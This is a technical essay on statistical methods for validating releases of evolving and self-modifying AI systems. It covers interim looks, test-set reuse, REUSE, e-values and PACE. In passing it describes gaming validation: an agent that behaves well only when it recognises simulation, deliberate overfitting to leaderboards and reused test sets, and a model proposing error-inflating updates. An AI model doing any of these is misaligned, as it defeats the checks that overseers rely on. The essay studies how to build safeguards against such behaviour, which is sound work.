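If the developer chooses 1,000 new tasks instead of 400, the level stays the same and only the cutoff changes. *Sedation in the intensive care unit with remifentanil/propofol versus midazolam/fentanyl* took this approach in a trial. It analysed the first 30 patients, used the results to plan at least 40 more, and compared the product of the two p-values with 0.0087.

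A level of 0.245 is almost five times the whole budget. It is safe because a bad candidate rarely does well enough in the first cohort to be tested at that level. Averaged over a borderline candidate's possible first results, the chance of a false release is still 5%. This argument replaces the requirement that the levels always add up to at most $\alpha$, but it works only if the candidate is bad at both looks or at neither.

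The candidate therefore has to stay frozen, just as it does when a developer loosens the cutoff because a candidate must pass two cohorts.

Neuhäuser and Bretz describe a drug study in which the claim changed between stages. The first stage compared two medium doses, with a p-value of 0.206, and the second compared a higher dose with a placebo, with a p-value of 0.0178. The product of the p-values was 0.00367, just below the bound of 0.0038 for a 2.5% test. This supports the conclusion that at least one comparison reflects a real effect, which was enough to show that the dose matters. For two versions of an AI system, the same result would show only that at least one meets the standard, which might not be the one the developer wants to release.

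The developer has to choose the combination rule before seeing any results, because trying two rules and keeping the better result would exceed the 5% limit. Another common rule, the *inverse normal* method, converts the p-values to normal scores and averages them. For p-values of 0.09 and 0.08, it gives an overall p-value of 0.026, while the product test gives 0.043. A frozen candidate with 14 failures in each of two cohorts fails the product test but passes the inverse normal test, and it would also have passed a single test planned for 800 tasks. Neuhäuser and Bretz note that one can argue for the inverse normal method when every stage tests the same null hypothesis, because the product test gives more weight to a single very small p-value.

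Combination tests require each later p-value to be valid given any earlier ones (conditional validity), but they don't strictly require independent cohorts. *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection* points out that in practice this condition often holds only approximately, for large samples. Exact binomial tests on fresh random tasks satisfy it at any sample size.

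### Changing a plan halfway through

A developer may decide to change a test after it has started. Proschan and Hunsberger (1995) showed how to recalculate a trial's sample size from interim results, and *A general statistical principle for changing a design any time* (Müller and Schäfer, 2004) extended the idea to other changes made at any point in a trial. Under its *conditional error principle*, the developer calculates the chance that a bad candidate would pass under the original plan, given the results so far. The developer can then replace the rest of the plan with any test whose chance of passing a bad candidate is no higher.

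In the earlier example of an 800-task test, a borderline system with 14 failures in the first 400 tasks still had a 15% chance of passing, which is the conditional error. The developer may replace the remaining tasks with 800 new ones, tested at a level of 15%, which allows up to 33 failures. If the candidate's true failure rate is 3%, the swap raises its chance of passing from about 85% to about 97%. The developer could instead divide the 15% between two further looks.

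The principle works because the new test is never more lenient than the old one after any interim result. If $A$ is the conditional error under the original plan, then

$$P(\text{false release}) = E\bigl[P(\text{false release} \mid \text{results so far})\bigr] \le E[A] \le \alpha.$$

*Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (2020) says that researchers can use the principle even if they had not planned an interim analysis. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, add that the results so far may determine when the change happens. Group-sequential boundaries do not allow this.

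Brannath and Fischer also express the product test in terms of conditional errors, which are the second-stage levels in the table. With more than two stages, each new conditional error must be no larger on average than the last, and the developer must specify each stage before collecting its data.

The principle does not allow another test after a candidate has failed a completed one. A candidate with 13 failures in a completed 400-task test has failed under the original plan, so its conditional error is zero. After a poor start, the conditional error can be almost zero even though the test is unfinished. With 25 failures in the first half of the 800-task plan, it is about 1 in 80,000. The candidate also has to stay frozen, as in a combination test.

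### Continual validation of AI analysts

Sun and colleagues apply the changing-candidates theorem to AI agents that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a new product feature works. Developers, or the agents themselves, keep changing the prompts, tools and decision rules. The method, *continual validation*, tests each new version on newly simulated data before release.

The quality being tested is itself an error rate: how often the agent claims an effect when there is none. The method therefore has two limits. A version is bad if it makes false claims in more than 4.52% of studies under any of the simulated conditions, and the chance of ever releasing a bad version must be at most 0.5%. These limits ensure that any one decision is wrong at most 5% of the time when there is no effect. In the worst case, a bad version is in use with probability 0.005 and always makes a false claim,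 while an acceptable version does so with probability 0.0452:

$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0452 = 0.05.$$

For each update $r$, the procedure is as follows:

1. The validator freezes the new version and fixes the number of datasets to simulate.
2. It draws new random seeds and simulates datasets with no true effect under each of a set of conditions, such as different sample sizes and dropout rates.
3. It runs the version on all of them and calculates an upper confidence bound on its error rate for each condition.
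4. It releases the version only if every bound is at most 4.52%, and otherwise keeps the current one.

The bounds for update $r$ may be wrong with probability at most

$$\delta_r = \frac{6 \times 0.004}{\pi^2 r^2}.$$

These levels add up to 0.004 over an endless series of updates. The remaining 0.001 covers possible errors in validating a standard reference analysis, which the method runs on the same datasets to reduce the number of simulations. The levels don't have to be split further among the conditions, because a version has to pass under all of them.

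By the theorem, the chance of ever releasing a bad version is at most 0.5%, regardless of how many updates the developer makes or how it chooses them. The validator simulates its data after freezing the version, so each test is valid given the history, and the tests' significance levels add up to the 0.5% total. The validator has to finish all the planned simulations before deciding, because stopping at a favourable moment would invalidate the bounds.

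Sun and colleagues also prove that sufficiently good versions are likely to pass. For a version whose error rate is one percentage point below the limit, their formula requires about 24,000 datasets per condition at the first update and 41,000 at the tenth, provided the number of conditions is modest. Simulation makes these numbers practical, particularly because the agents in the experiments used fixed code for their calculations, which the validator could test without calling a language model each time.

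### Two experiments with evolving analysts

In both experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer. In each of ten rounds, it received a performance report and feedback on its earlier proposals, then proposed one update. Sun and colleagues ran each release method 20 times from the same cautious starting version, then estimated the true error rate of every released version from separate simulations.

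In the first experiment, the agent decided whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference drug. A false claim meant declaring the two equivalent when the ratio of their average exposures was below 0.80 or above 1.25. In the second, the agent decided after a 14-day trial whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. A false claim meant launching a feature that did not increase purchases.

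Without validation, the error rate of the released versions reached 9.8% in the first experiment and 18.3% in the second. With continual validation, it was at most 4.5% and 4.4%. The table compares all five methods and gives power as a share of what an ideal developer would achieve by releasing only valid updates that increased power.

| Release method | Runs that released a version above 5%: drugs | Runs that released a version above 5%: features | Power: drugs | Power: features |
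|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 100% | 60% | – | – |
| Release if power improves | 100% | 95% | – | – |
| Same simulated benchmark every time | 20% | 0% | – | 98% |
| Fixed menu of versions, tested once | 0% | 0% | 52% | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% | 82% | 96% |

Releasing any update that improved power was sometimes worse than no validation. In the feature experiment, this policy's error rate reached 81.7%, because an agent can find more real effects by claiming effects more often. The fixed menu was safe but lost power because it could not include decision rules that the developer invented later. Under continual validation, such rules made up 32% of the updates in the drug experiment and 21% in the feature experiment.

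In the feature experiment, the fixed benchmark did slightly better than continual validation. All six updates that would have exceeded 5% did so under conditions the benchmark covered. In the drug experiment, the harmful updates exceeded 5% under conditions outside the benchmark, and some of them passed. New data therefore helped only in the drug experiment, which a developer could not have known in advance.

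Continual validation rejected 30 updates in the feature experiment, 28 with error rates above 4.52% and two just below it. In one run, the model proposed checking the trial every day instead of only on day 14, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the model proposed launching early only for very small p-values and adjusting the threshold on day 14, similar to the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. The final version had an error rate of 4.3%.

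The experiments cannot confirm the 0.5% limit by themselves. A method that released a bad version in 14% of runs would still have a 5% chance of releasing none in 20 runs. The evidence for the limit is the theorem. The experiments show that useful updates can pass and that a model acting as developer will propose harmful ones.

### What simulation leaves untested

The theorem covers only the conditions that the validator simulates. Sun and colleagues also tested the released versions under conditions that no method had used. In the drug experiment, the error rate stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of these 690 conditions and reached 5.8% in the worst. The rates above 5% occurred in two datasets, when the volunteers' responses to the drugs affected whether they dropped out. In the feature experiment, the error rate was at most 4.4% in all 116 extra conditions.

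Drawing some conditions at random makes gaps less likely. In a further test, the validator used random conditions and rejected twelve updates that would have raised the error at sample sizes outside the original set. The final versions kept 79% of the ideal power, compared with 82% before.

The guarantee also assumes that real studies produce data like the simulated ones, and that the agent cannot tell the two apart. An agent that recognised a simulation could follow the rules there and break them in real studies, and no number of simulated datasets would reveal it. The agent also must not learn from one study to the next while a version is in use, because it would then no longer be the version that passed. The method counts no error when the agent refers a study to a human, so its error limit does not cover the human's errors.

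For many AI systems, nobody can simulate the tasks the way a statistician can simulate any number of drug trials with known correct answers. To measure how often a coding assistant damages a customer's files, a developer has to collect realistic tasks and check the results, and may run out of new tasks while many new versions still need testing.

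## What can be done when there is no fresh cohort for every look?

A developer with no new tasks can keep using one test set if the engineers learn very little from each look and the levels allow for what they do learn. Dividing the error budget isn't enough by itself. When earlier results shape the next candidate, the sum rule relies on conditional validity, which reusing a test set breaks.

### How a candidate comes to depend on its test set

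When a developer reuses a test set, the earlier scores come from the same tasks that the next candidate will face. If engineers use those scores to build the candidate, it depends on which tasks are in the set. The binomial formula then no longer gives its chance of passing, because the formula applies to tasks drawn at random after the developer has frozen the candidate.

In the extreme case, a system that has stored the answers to all 400 test tasks passes without a failure even if it fails every other task, and no practical division of the error budget would stop it from passing.

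Engineers can overfit to a test set without seeing the tasks. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which participants submit a list of yes/no answers and receive a score. The attacker submits many random lists, keeps those that score above half, and takes a majority vote for each answer. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the combined list would score about 61%, although it would be right only half the time on any other cases.

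An analyst can make the same mistake without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 variables and a yes/no label, all random noise. A simulated analyst chose variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and test data, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on the 10,000 test cases, but its true accuracy was 50% because the variables carried no information about the label.

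Reuse does not always do this much damage. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. They suggest that participants who only check whether a new entry is well above their previous best learn little about the test set. A developer who wants a guarantee can't assume that engineers will use the results only in this way.

### Revealing less at each look

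The theory of reusing data safely began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which studied how to answer a long series of questions about one dataset when each question may depend on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues then applied the theory to test sets.

Their method, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the test set. The analyst has full access to separate training data and asks for a figure such as a model's accuracy. Thresholdout calculates it on the training and test sets. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the test figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance of such answers. Once the allowance runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

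In the experiment with random variables, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and in a second experiment it still let the analyst find variables that did predict the label. But both experiments used less noise than the proof requires. An analyst relying on the paper's theorem would need about 4 million test cases to answer ten questions to within five percentage points, with a 5% chance of error and an allowance of one noisy answer. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use.

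They also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and limits the number of yes answers. The analyst's next question can depend on the test set only through the answers so far. If there are $\ell$ possible strings of answers, the chance of an error at the next question is at most $\ell$ times what it would be on fresh data. Nine answers with at most two yeses can form $1+9+36=46$ strings, so testing the next question at level 0.001 gives an error rate of at most 4.6%.

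Blum and Hardt's Ladder keeps a competition's scoreboard accurate by the same kind of counting. It publishes a participant's new score, rounded, only if that score beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many entries the participant submits. For $k$ entries and $n$ test cases, the error grows at most like $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. If the organiser publishes every exact score, an attacker can make the error grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

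The guarantee depends on counting a participant's entries together. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the required number of test cases grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Ladder also isn't a release test. Its practical version sets the margin at one standard error, which is roughly a test at the 15% level, and Blum and Hardt call this a heuristic.

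### Counting the candidates that might have come next

Feng, Pennello and colleagues control errors in the release decision itself in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to let companies update medical software while keeping it safe and effective. Large, high-quality test sets are hard to get in medicine, so they wanted to test many changes on the same set. Their method tells the developer only whether each change passed.

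Suppose the engineers submit version A first, then version B if A passes or version C if it fails. They may not have built B or C yet, but the way they work and whether A passes determine which they will submit. Only three comparisons are possible over the two looks, and the test set does not affect what A, B and C are. If each test has a level of 0.05/3, the chance that any of the three would wrongly pass is at most 5%. The developer runs only two of the tests, but the limit covers whichever two they are.

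The number of possible comparisons roughly doubles with each look, reaching $2^T-1$ over $T$ looks. With ten looks there are 1,023 possible comparisons, so splitting a 5% error budget equally gives each one a significance level of about 0.00005. With twenty looks there are more than a million.

An equal split wastes most of the budget on versions that nobody will build. Feng and colleagues let the developer assign more of it to the more likely paths and carry a test's level over to later tests when a candidate passes, as online fallback does. Two further methods use the similarity between successive versions, whose errors tend to overlap. In one, the developer files a plan for updates beforehand, and candidates that resemble the planned ones are held to a looser cutoff.

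Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who tried to overfit to 100 test cases over 50 changes. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change was a bad one. Testing each change at the 10% level approved at least one bad change in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that the model had improved, but on average it had become worse. The corrected methods kept the error within 10%. The 75% includes the ordinary inflation from 50 attempts, so it does not measure the effect of reusing the test cases alone.

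In another simulation, most updates were improvements, and the developer could test 15 of them on 800 cases. The equal split approved an average of two updates. Passing levels on raised the average to 4.5, and the two methods that used the similarity between versions averaged 5 and 5.5.

### How REUSE sets the level

REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues for AI systems that modify themselves, also returns only the decision, but it needs no maximum number of looks. It works as follows:

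1. Before the search starts, the developer draws a random test set and keeps it away from everything that will shape the candidates.
2. At each look, the engineers or an AI system submit $K$ candidates. They may use any development data and all earlier release decisions.
3. The tester runs each candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and considers only the tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails.
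4. If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each of these tasks with probability at most one half. The p-value is the chance of at least as many heads in that number of fair coin tosses.
5. If any candidates pass, the tester releases the one with the largest measured gain. The engineers learn which candidate won, or that none did.

After $p$ releases in the first $t-1$ looks, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways to arrange those releases and $K^p$ ways to choose the winners. Each of these histories leads to $K$ new comparisons. REUSE gives each comparison the level

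$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

Adding the levels over every possible comparison cancels the number of histories:

$$\sum_{t\ge1}\sum_{p=0}^{t-1}\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}\,\delta_{t,p} = \alpha\sum_{t\ge1}\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\sum_{p=0}^{t-1}\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)} \le \alpha.$$

The proof treats each possible history as fixed before anyone draws the tasks. The candidates in a fixed history do not depend on the test set, so the sign test is valid for them. The test may not be valid conditional on that history having occurred, because the same tasks helped determine which history occurred. REUSE limits the chance of an error anywhere among all the possible histories, including the one that occurs, but it does not restore conditional validity.

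With a 5% budget, one candidate per look and two earlier releases, the level at look 10 is

$$\frac{0.05}{110 \times 12 \times 36} \approx 0.000001.$$

The 36 is the number of ways to place two releases among nine looks, and the 12 comes from dividing the budget among possible numbers of releases. With the same weights for the looks, a test on a fresh cohort would have a level of $0.05/110$, or 0.00045, which is 432 times higher.

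The difference in evidence is much smaller. If the candidate and the incumbent differ on 100 tasks, the candidate needs this many wins to pass:

| Test at look 10 | Level | Wins needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test | 0.05 | 59 |
| Fresh cohort | 0.00045 | 67 |
| Reused set, no earlier releases | 0.00023 | 68 |
| Reused set, one earlier release | 0.0000084 | 72 |
| Reused set, two earlier releases | 0.0000011 | 74 |
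| Reused set, five earlier releases | 0.00000009 | 77 |

In practice, REUSE uses half of each level for this test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. After two releases, this split raises the number of wins required from 74 to 75.

The same levels can apply to a fixed standard, such as the 5% failure rate in the running example. With 400 reused tasks and a level of 0.000001, a candidate can fail at most two tasks and still pass, so one with a 2% failure rate has about a 1% chance of passing. With about 1,250 reused tasks, its chance is 80%. A fresh cohort at look 10 would need 673 tasks to give it the same chance, but all ten fresh cohorts would need more than 5,000 in total. A developer with a fixed number of tasks may therefore do better to keep them in one large test set than to divide them into ten small ones.

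REUSE becomes stricter after a release because even the release decisions alone reveal something about the test set. Sun and colleagues construct a developer who exploits this. The developer attaches a useless tweak to a small real improvement, chosen so that the candidate passes only if the tweak happens to do well on the test tasks. Each release therefore identifies a lucky tweak, and after collecting several, the developer combines them in a candidate that is no real improvement over the incumbent. If 16 independent tweaks each look one standard error better than they are, together they look four standard errors better.

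Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of tests with a cutoff on a standardised score, stopping this developer requires a cutoff that rises with the number of releases. Their construction uses graded scores, so it does not prove that every pass/fail test needs the same increase.

### Two hundred rounds on one test set

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a patch of land. In each of 200 rounds, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the program. The researchers ran each release rule 30 times with a test set of 2,000 cases and 30 times with 10,000. They then measured the true effect of each release on 50,000 cases that none of the rules had used.

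Five of the rules released whichever version had the largest positive gain on the test set. They differed in which earlier version the model edited next, following published self-improvement systems such as SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Another rule tested every candidate at the 5% level, imitating a method called PACE. The last competing rule divided 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests.

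| Release rule | False releases, 2,000 cases | False releases, 10,000 cases | True improvement, 2,000 cases | True improvement, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain wins (five rules) | 18–21% | 8–17% | 3.9–7.0 points | 4.0–7.2 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 3 of 243 | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Equal split over 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 0 of 194 | 2.4 points | 6.9 points |
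| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 0 of 177 | 7.0 points | 7.2 points |

REUSE made no false releases and improved the program about as much as the best of the other rules. With 2,000 cases, the equal split was also safe but improved the program only a little. With 10,000, it came close to REUSE.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting histories. The language model saw its test scores under the rival rules but only the decisions under REUSE. With REUSE, it could also build up improvements on 20,000 development cases before submitting a version. In ten further runs with 2,000 test cases, it used the test set only about four times per run. On the fourth use, after two releases, the sign test would have a level of about 0.000035, almost the same as the 0.000031 under the equal split. The extra progress therefore probably came from submitting larger improvements, not from easier tests. When Sun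 and colleagues instead tested one small change in every round, REUSE averaged 1.0 releases per run with 2,000 cases, down from 3.2.

The equal split made no false releases in 30 runs, even though the model saw its scores. Adaptation to the test set therefore seems to have caused few false releases in this experiment, and most of the other methods' errors came from releasing small gains without a proper test. This result is also only weak evidence that the equal split stays within the 5% limit, because a method that made a false release in 5% of runs would have a 21% chance of making none in 30.

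In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening on development data so that more bad candidates reached the final test on 10,000 cases. In ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement and released 47 that did. Without the final test, the process made six false releases.

### Working without scores

Engineers can work without seeing test scores if they have enough development data to diagnose failures. In the experiment, the language model received its accuracy on the development cases and its error rates for 14 subgroups of them. Developers of a coding assistant would need a similar supply of realistic tasks with checked results. If they have only a few hundred, they may not have enough for both development and testing.

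Someone other than the engineers should keep the test set and run the candidates on it. The tester also has to withhold any logs or stored memory that would reveal the tasks to the engineers or to a later version of the system.

Feng and colleagues note that developers often want p-values and confidence intervals as well as decisions. REUSE can record a guaranteed lower bound on the total improvement without showing it to the engineers during the search. With 10,000 test cases, its tighter bound averaged 5.3 points, while the true improvement averaged 7.2. With 2,000 cases, the bound averaged 3.1 points and the true improvement averaged 7.0.

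A developer who plans to release limited information about scores can account for it by counting the extra histories it creates. Telling the engineers once which of ten bands a score fell into multiplies the number of histories by ten, so every later level has to be ten times smaller. In the example with two earlier releases, the candidate would then need 76 wins out of 100 instead of 74.

Revealing exact scores requires a much stricter test. The number of failures in 400 tasks has 401 possible values, so three looks allow more than 64 million sequences of scores. If the developer reveals the exact count each time and divides the level at the fourth look among all those sequences, even a candidate with no failures cannot pass. This calculation allows for engineers who exploit the scores as fully as possible, but real engineers may overfit much less.

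Accidental leaks are harder to allow for, because whether someone shares a score may depend on the score itself. If the engineers learn which tasks failed, they can write a fix for each one. The developer should then treat the old test set as development data and draw a new set before the next release decision.

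## Can a test stay valid whenever one chooses to stop?

A test of a frozen candidate stays valid whenever and for whatever reason the developer stops, if it measures evidence as the winnings from a fair bet. Such a test needs no schedule of looks and no spending function. It usually has less power than a test with a few planned looks, and its guarantee covers only one candidate, not a series.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

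Suppose a developer runs a candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and will release the candidate only if it is better. As in REUSE, the comparison uses only the deciding tasks, on which one system succeeds and the other fails. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each deciding task with probability at most one half.

The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each deciding task, stakes half of the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The average multiplier is 1 if the two systems are equally good and below 1 if the candidate is worse, so large winnings are evidence that the candidate is better. The developer releases the candidate if the wealth reaches 20.

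Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so the fastest possible release takes eight. A loss halves the wealth, and it takes about 1.7 wins to make up for that:

| Losses so far | Wins needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 |

The final wealth in such a game is an *e-value*, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The running wealth is an *e-process*. Under the null hypothesis, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the developer stops, even if they decide when to stop based on the results so far. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) build a general theory of testing on this idea in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

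The developer can stake any fraction of the wealth, not just half, as long as the fraction is fixed before seeing the next result. It may depend on earlier results. But a poor choice can make the test miss a real improvement. If the developer stakes half each time, the wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the deciding tasks. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, yet the wealth has slightly less than an even chance of ever reaching 20. If the developer stakes a fifth instead, the wealth is certain to reach 20 eventually with the same candidate, after about 150 deciding tasks on average.

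### Why a wealth of 20 means a 5% error

The threshold of 20 is 1/0.05. *Ville's inequality* states that if the null hypothesis is true, an e-process $W_n$ that starts at 1 satisfies

$$P\bigl(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\bigr) \le \alpha.$$

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) traces the result to Ville's 1939 work, which predates Wald's better-known sequential test by several years.

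The proof is short. Imagine a gambler who stops as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, or after $N$ bets if it never does. No bet is favourable under the null hypothesis, and stopping on the basis of past results cannot make the game favourable, so the gambler's expected final wealth is at most 1. A gambler who reached the threshold leaves with at least $1/\alpha$, and any other leaves with at least 0. Therefore

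$$\frac1\alpha \, P(\text{reaching } 1/\alpha \text{ within } N \text{ bets}) \le 1.$$

This holds for every $N$, so it also holds for a game without end.

The true error is usually lower than the limit. De la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference exactly. For a threshold $b$ and at most $N$ bets, they show that

$$1 = b\,P(\text{reaching } b) + V + D + R.$$

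$V$ is the expected amount by which the wealth overshoots the threshold, $D$ is the expected loss from unfavourable bets before that point, and $R$ is the expected wealth of games that end below the threshold. In the game above, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent has about a 4.1% chance of ever reaching 20. This is less than 5% because the wealth jumps past 20, for example to 25.6.

A developer who agrees to a maximum number of bets can use a lower threshold. With at most 20 deciding tasks, an equally good candidate has only a 2.1% chance of reaching the threshold of 20. The developer can lower the threshold to 12, which raises that chance to 4.8%. A candidate that wins 75% of the deciding tasks then passes 69% of the time instead of 53%. However, the developer cannot continue past the twentieth deciding task.

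### Failed cohorts have to stay in the account

If a frozen candidate's wealth has not reached 20 by the end of a cohort, the developer can draw a new, disjoint cohort and carry that wealth into it. This is the same as multiplying the e-values from the two cohorts. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, prove that the product remains a valid e-process as long as each new factor has an expected value of at most 1, given everything that came before. A fresh random cohort meets this condition. The developer doesn't need to have planned the second cohort, and can even draw it because the first result looked promising.

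Suppose a candidate goes through three cohorts and first reaches a wealth of 20, counting from the start of a cohort, at the end of the third:

| Cohort | Wins | Losses | Wealth if each cohort starts at 1 | Wealth carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 28.8 | 0.03 |

A developer who resets the wealth to 1 after each failure would release this candidate, but with the wealth carried over, the candidate is far from release. It has won 29 of 51 deciding tasks, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The product depends only on those totals, not on how the tasks are split into cohorts.

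Restarting the game gives a candidate repeated chances to pass, which inflates the error rate again. If each cohort is large, an equally good candidate has about a 4% chance of reaching 20 in each game, and about a 34% chance of doing so in at least one of ten. Each game is valid at any stopping time, but that guarantee doesn't cover a developer who chooses among several games.

A developer can validly restart the game for each cohort by dividing the initial wealth among the cohorts beforehand. With five cohorts, each game starts at 0.2 and still has to reach 20, which takes 12 straight wins instead of 8. This is equivalent to splitting the error budget equally, because the required hundredfold gain corresponds to a level of 1% for each cohort. The developer must choose between dividing the wealth and carrying it over before the first cohort, because otherwise it could pick whichever method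 gave the better result.

As with combination tests, the product supports a release only if the candidate and the claim stay the same in every cohort.

### PACE: a betting test for agents that modify themselves

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the game with half-wealth stakes to AI agents that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Such agents usually keep any change that raises their score on a small set of development tasks. Because the score is noisy, they also keep many changes that do not help, which the paper calls false commits. PACE runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, keeps the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

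The agents were versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. A second language model proposed one change to the agent's instructions in each round. Every round reused the same 40 development tasks, and a separate set of 120 tasks measured whether each accepted change really helped. The main tests used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Further tests used SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic problems, and ARC-Challenge, a collection of multiple-choice science questions.

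In one set of experiments, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the agent could remove for a large gain. In the other, there was no large gain to find and the agent's answers were partly random. ZayxShawn ran the planted GSM8K experiment with five random seeds and the others with three.

| Experiment | Model size | Changes kept per run, any higher score | False | Changes kept per run, PACE | False |
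|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, planted gain | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | 0% |
| GSM8K, planted gain | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | 0% |
| SVAMP, planted gain | 1.5B | 5.3 | 43% | 1.0 | 0% |
| SVAMP, planted gain | 3B | 2.7 | 11% | 1.0 | 0% |
| GSM8K, no planted gain | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | 33% |
| GSM8K, no planted gain | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | 33% |
| GSM8K, no planted gain | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | – |
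| SVAMP, no planted gain | 1.5B | 12.0 | 74% | 0.0 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, no planted gain | 1.5B | 16.0 | 67% | 0.0 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, no planted gain | 3B | 14.0 | 93% | 0.0 | – |

PACE accepted the planted improvement every time and accepted no other change. At 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. At 3 billion, PACE raised it by 74 points on average and the usual rule by 54, but the usual rule's results varied too much between seeds for five runs to establish a difference. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it often stopped early. Without a planted improvement, false commits accumulated under the usual rule and lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 5 points.

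The experiments do not show that the betting test was necessary. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks also kept only the planted GSM8K improvement and made almost no commits when there was no planted gain. When ZayxShawn reduced the planted gain to 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average.

### Is control for each candidate enough?

ZayxShawn argues that an agent can test each candidate at the 5% level without correcting for the number of candidates. The paper states that its guarantee covers one decision, not the whole run, so if an agent tests 100 changes that bring no improvement, the guarantee allows five false commits on average.

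The chance of at least one false commit over a run can be high even with small test sets. Suppose an agent tests 20 changes, each exactly as good as the incumbent, with 20 deciding tasks for each. The chance of a false commit is 2.1% per change, but the chance of at least one over the run is about 35% if the tests are independent.

PACE's results are consistent with some inflation. In the GSM8K experiments without a planted gain, it kept 0.3 changes per run for each of the two smaller models, or one change in three runs. The reported false share of 33% makes sense only if it is an average over those three runs and the one change was false. PACE therefore seems to have kept a false change in 2 of the 18 runs without a planted gain, or 11%. Eighteen runs are too few to tell whether the true rate is above 5%.

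In Sun and colleagues' tree-cover experiment, the rule modelled on PACE made 436 releases, of which 7 were false, but up to 7 of its 60 runs (12%) had at least one false release. Controlling the error rate for each candidate can therefore keep most accepted changes sound without keeping the familywise error rate at 5%.

Reusing the 40 development tasks is a separate problem that weakens the guarantee even for a single candidate. The proof assumes that a candidate no better than the incumbent has at most an even chance of winning each deciding task, given the earlier results. A candidate fitted to the 40 tasks can break that assumption. ZayxShawn treats the effect of adaptation over the whole run as an empirical question and offers no theorem for it.

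The paper objects to error budgets because an open-ended run has no known number of tests, and because small levels could reject real improvements. Budgets whose shares keep shrinking resolve the first objection. The second depends on the size of the improvement. Dividing 5% equally among 20 rounds raises the threshold from 20 to 400, which takes 15 straight wins to reach. A gain of 57 points on 40 tasks means about 23 more wins than losses, which would normally be enough, but the 18-point gain would usually have failed. For a guarantee over the whole run, the agent would also need fresh tasks, or levels that account for reuse.

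### When a coding system may hand over its answer

Repeated looks also occur when a single AI system works on one task. A coding system writes a program, tests it, revises it and tests it again, and it could hand over the result after any good score. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses an e-process to decide when to stop. The null hypothesis is that the system cannot reliably solve the task.

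Before use, they collect programs that scored well on the visible tests but were wrong. When the system writes a new program with score $S$, they compare it with the scores $R_1, \dots, R_n$ of these deceptive failures:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } R_i \ge S}{n+1}.$$

A function turns each p-value into a multiplier. Smaller p-values give larger multipliers, and the average multiplier is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The system returns its program once the product of the multipliers reaches $1/\alpha$.

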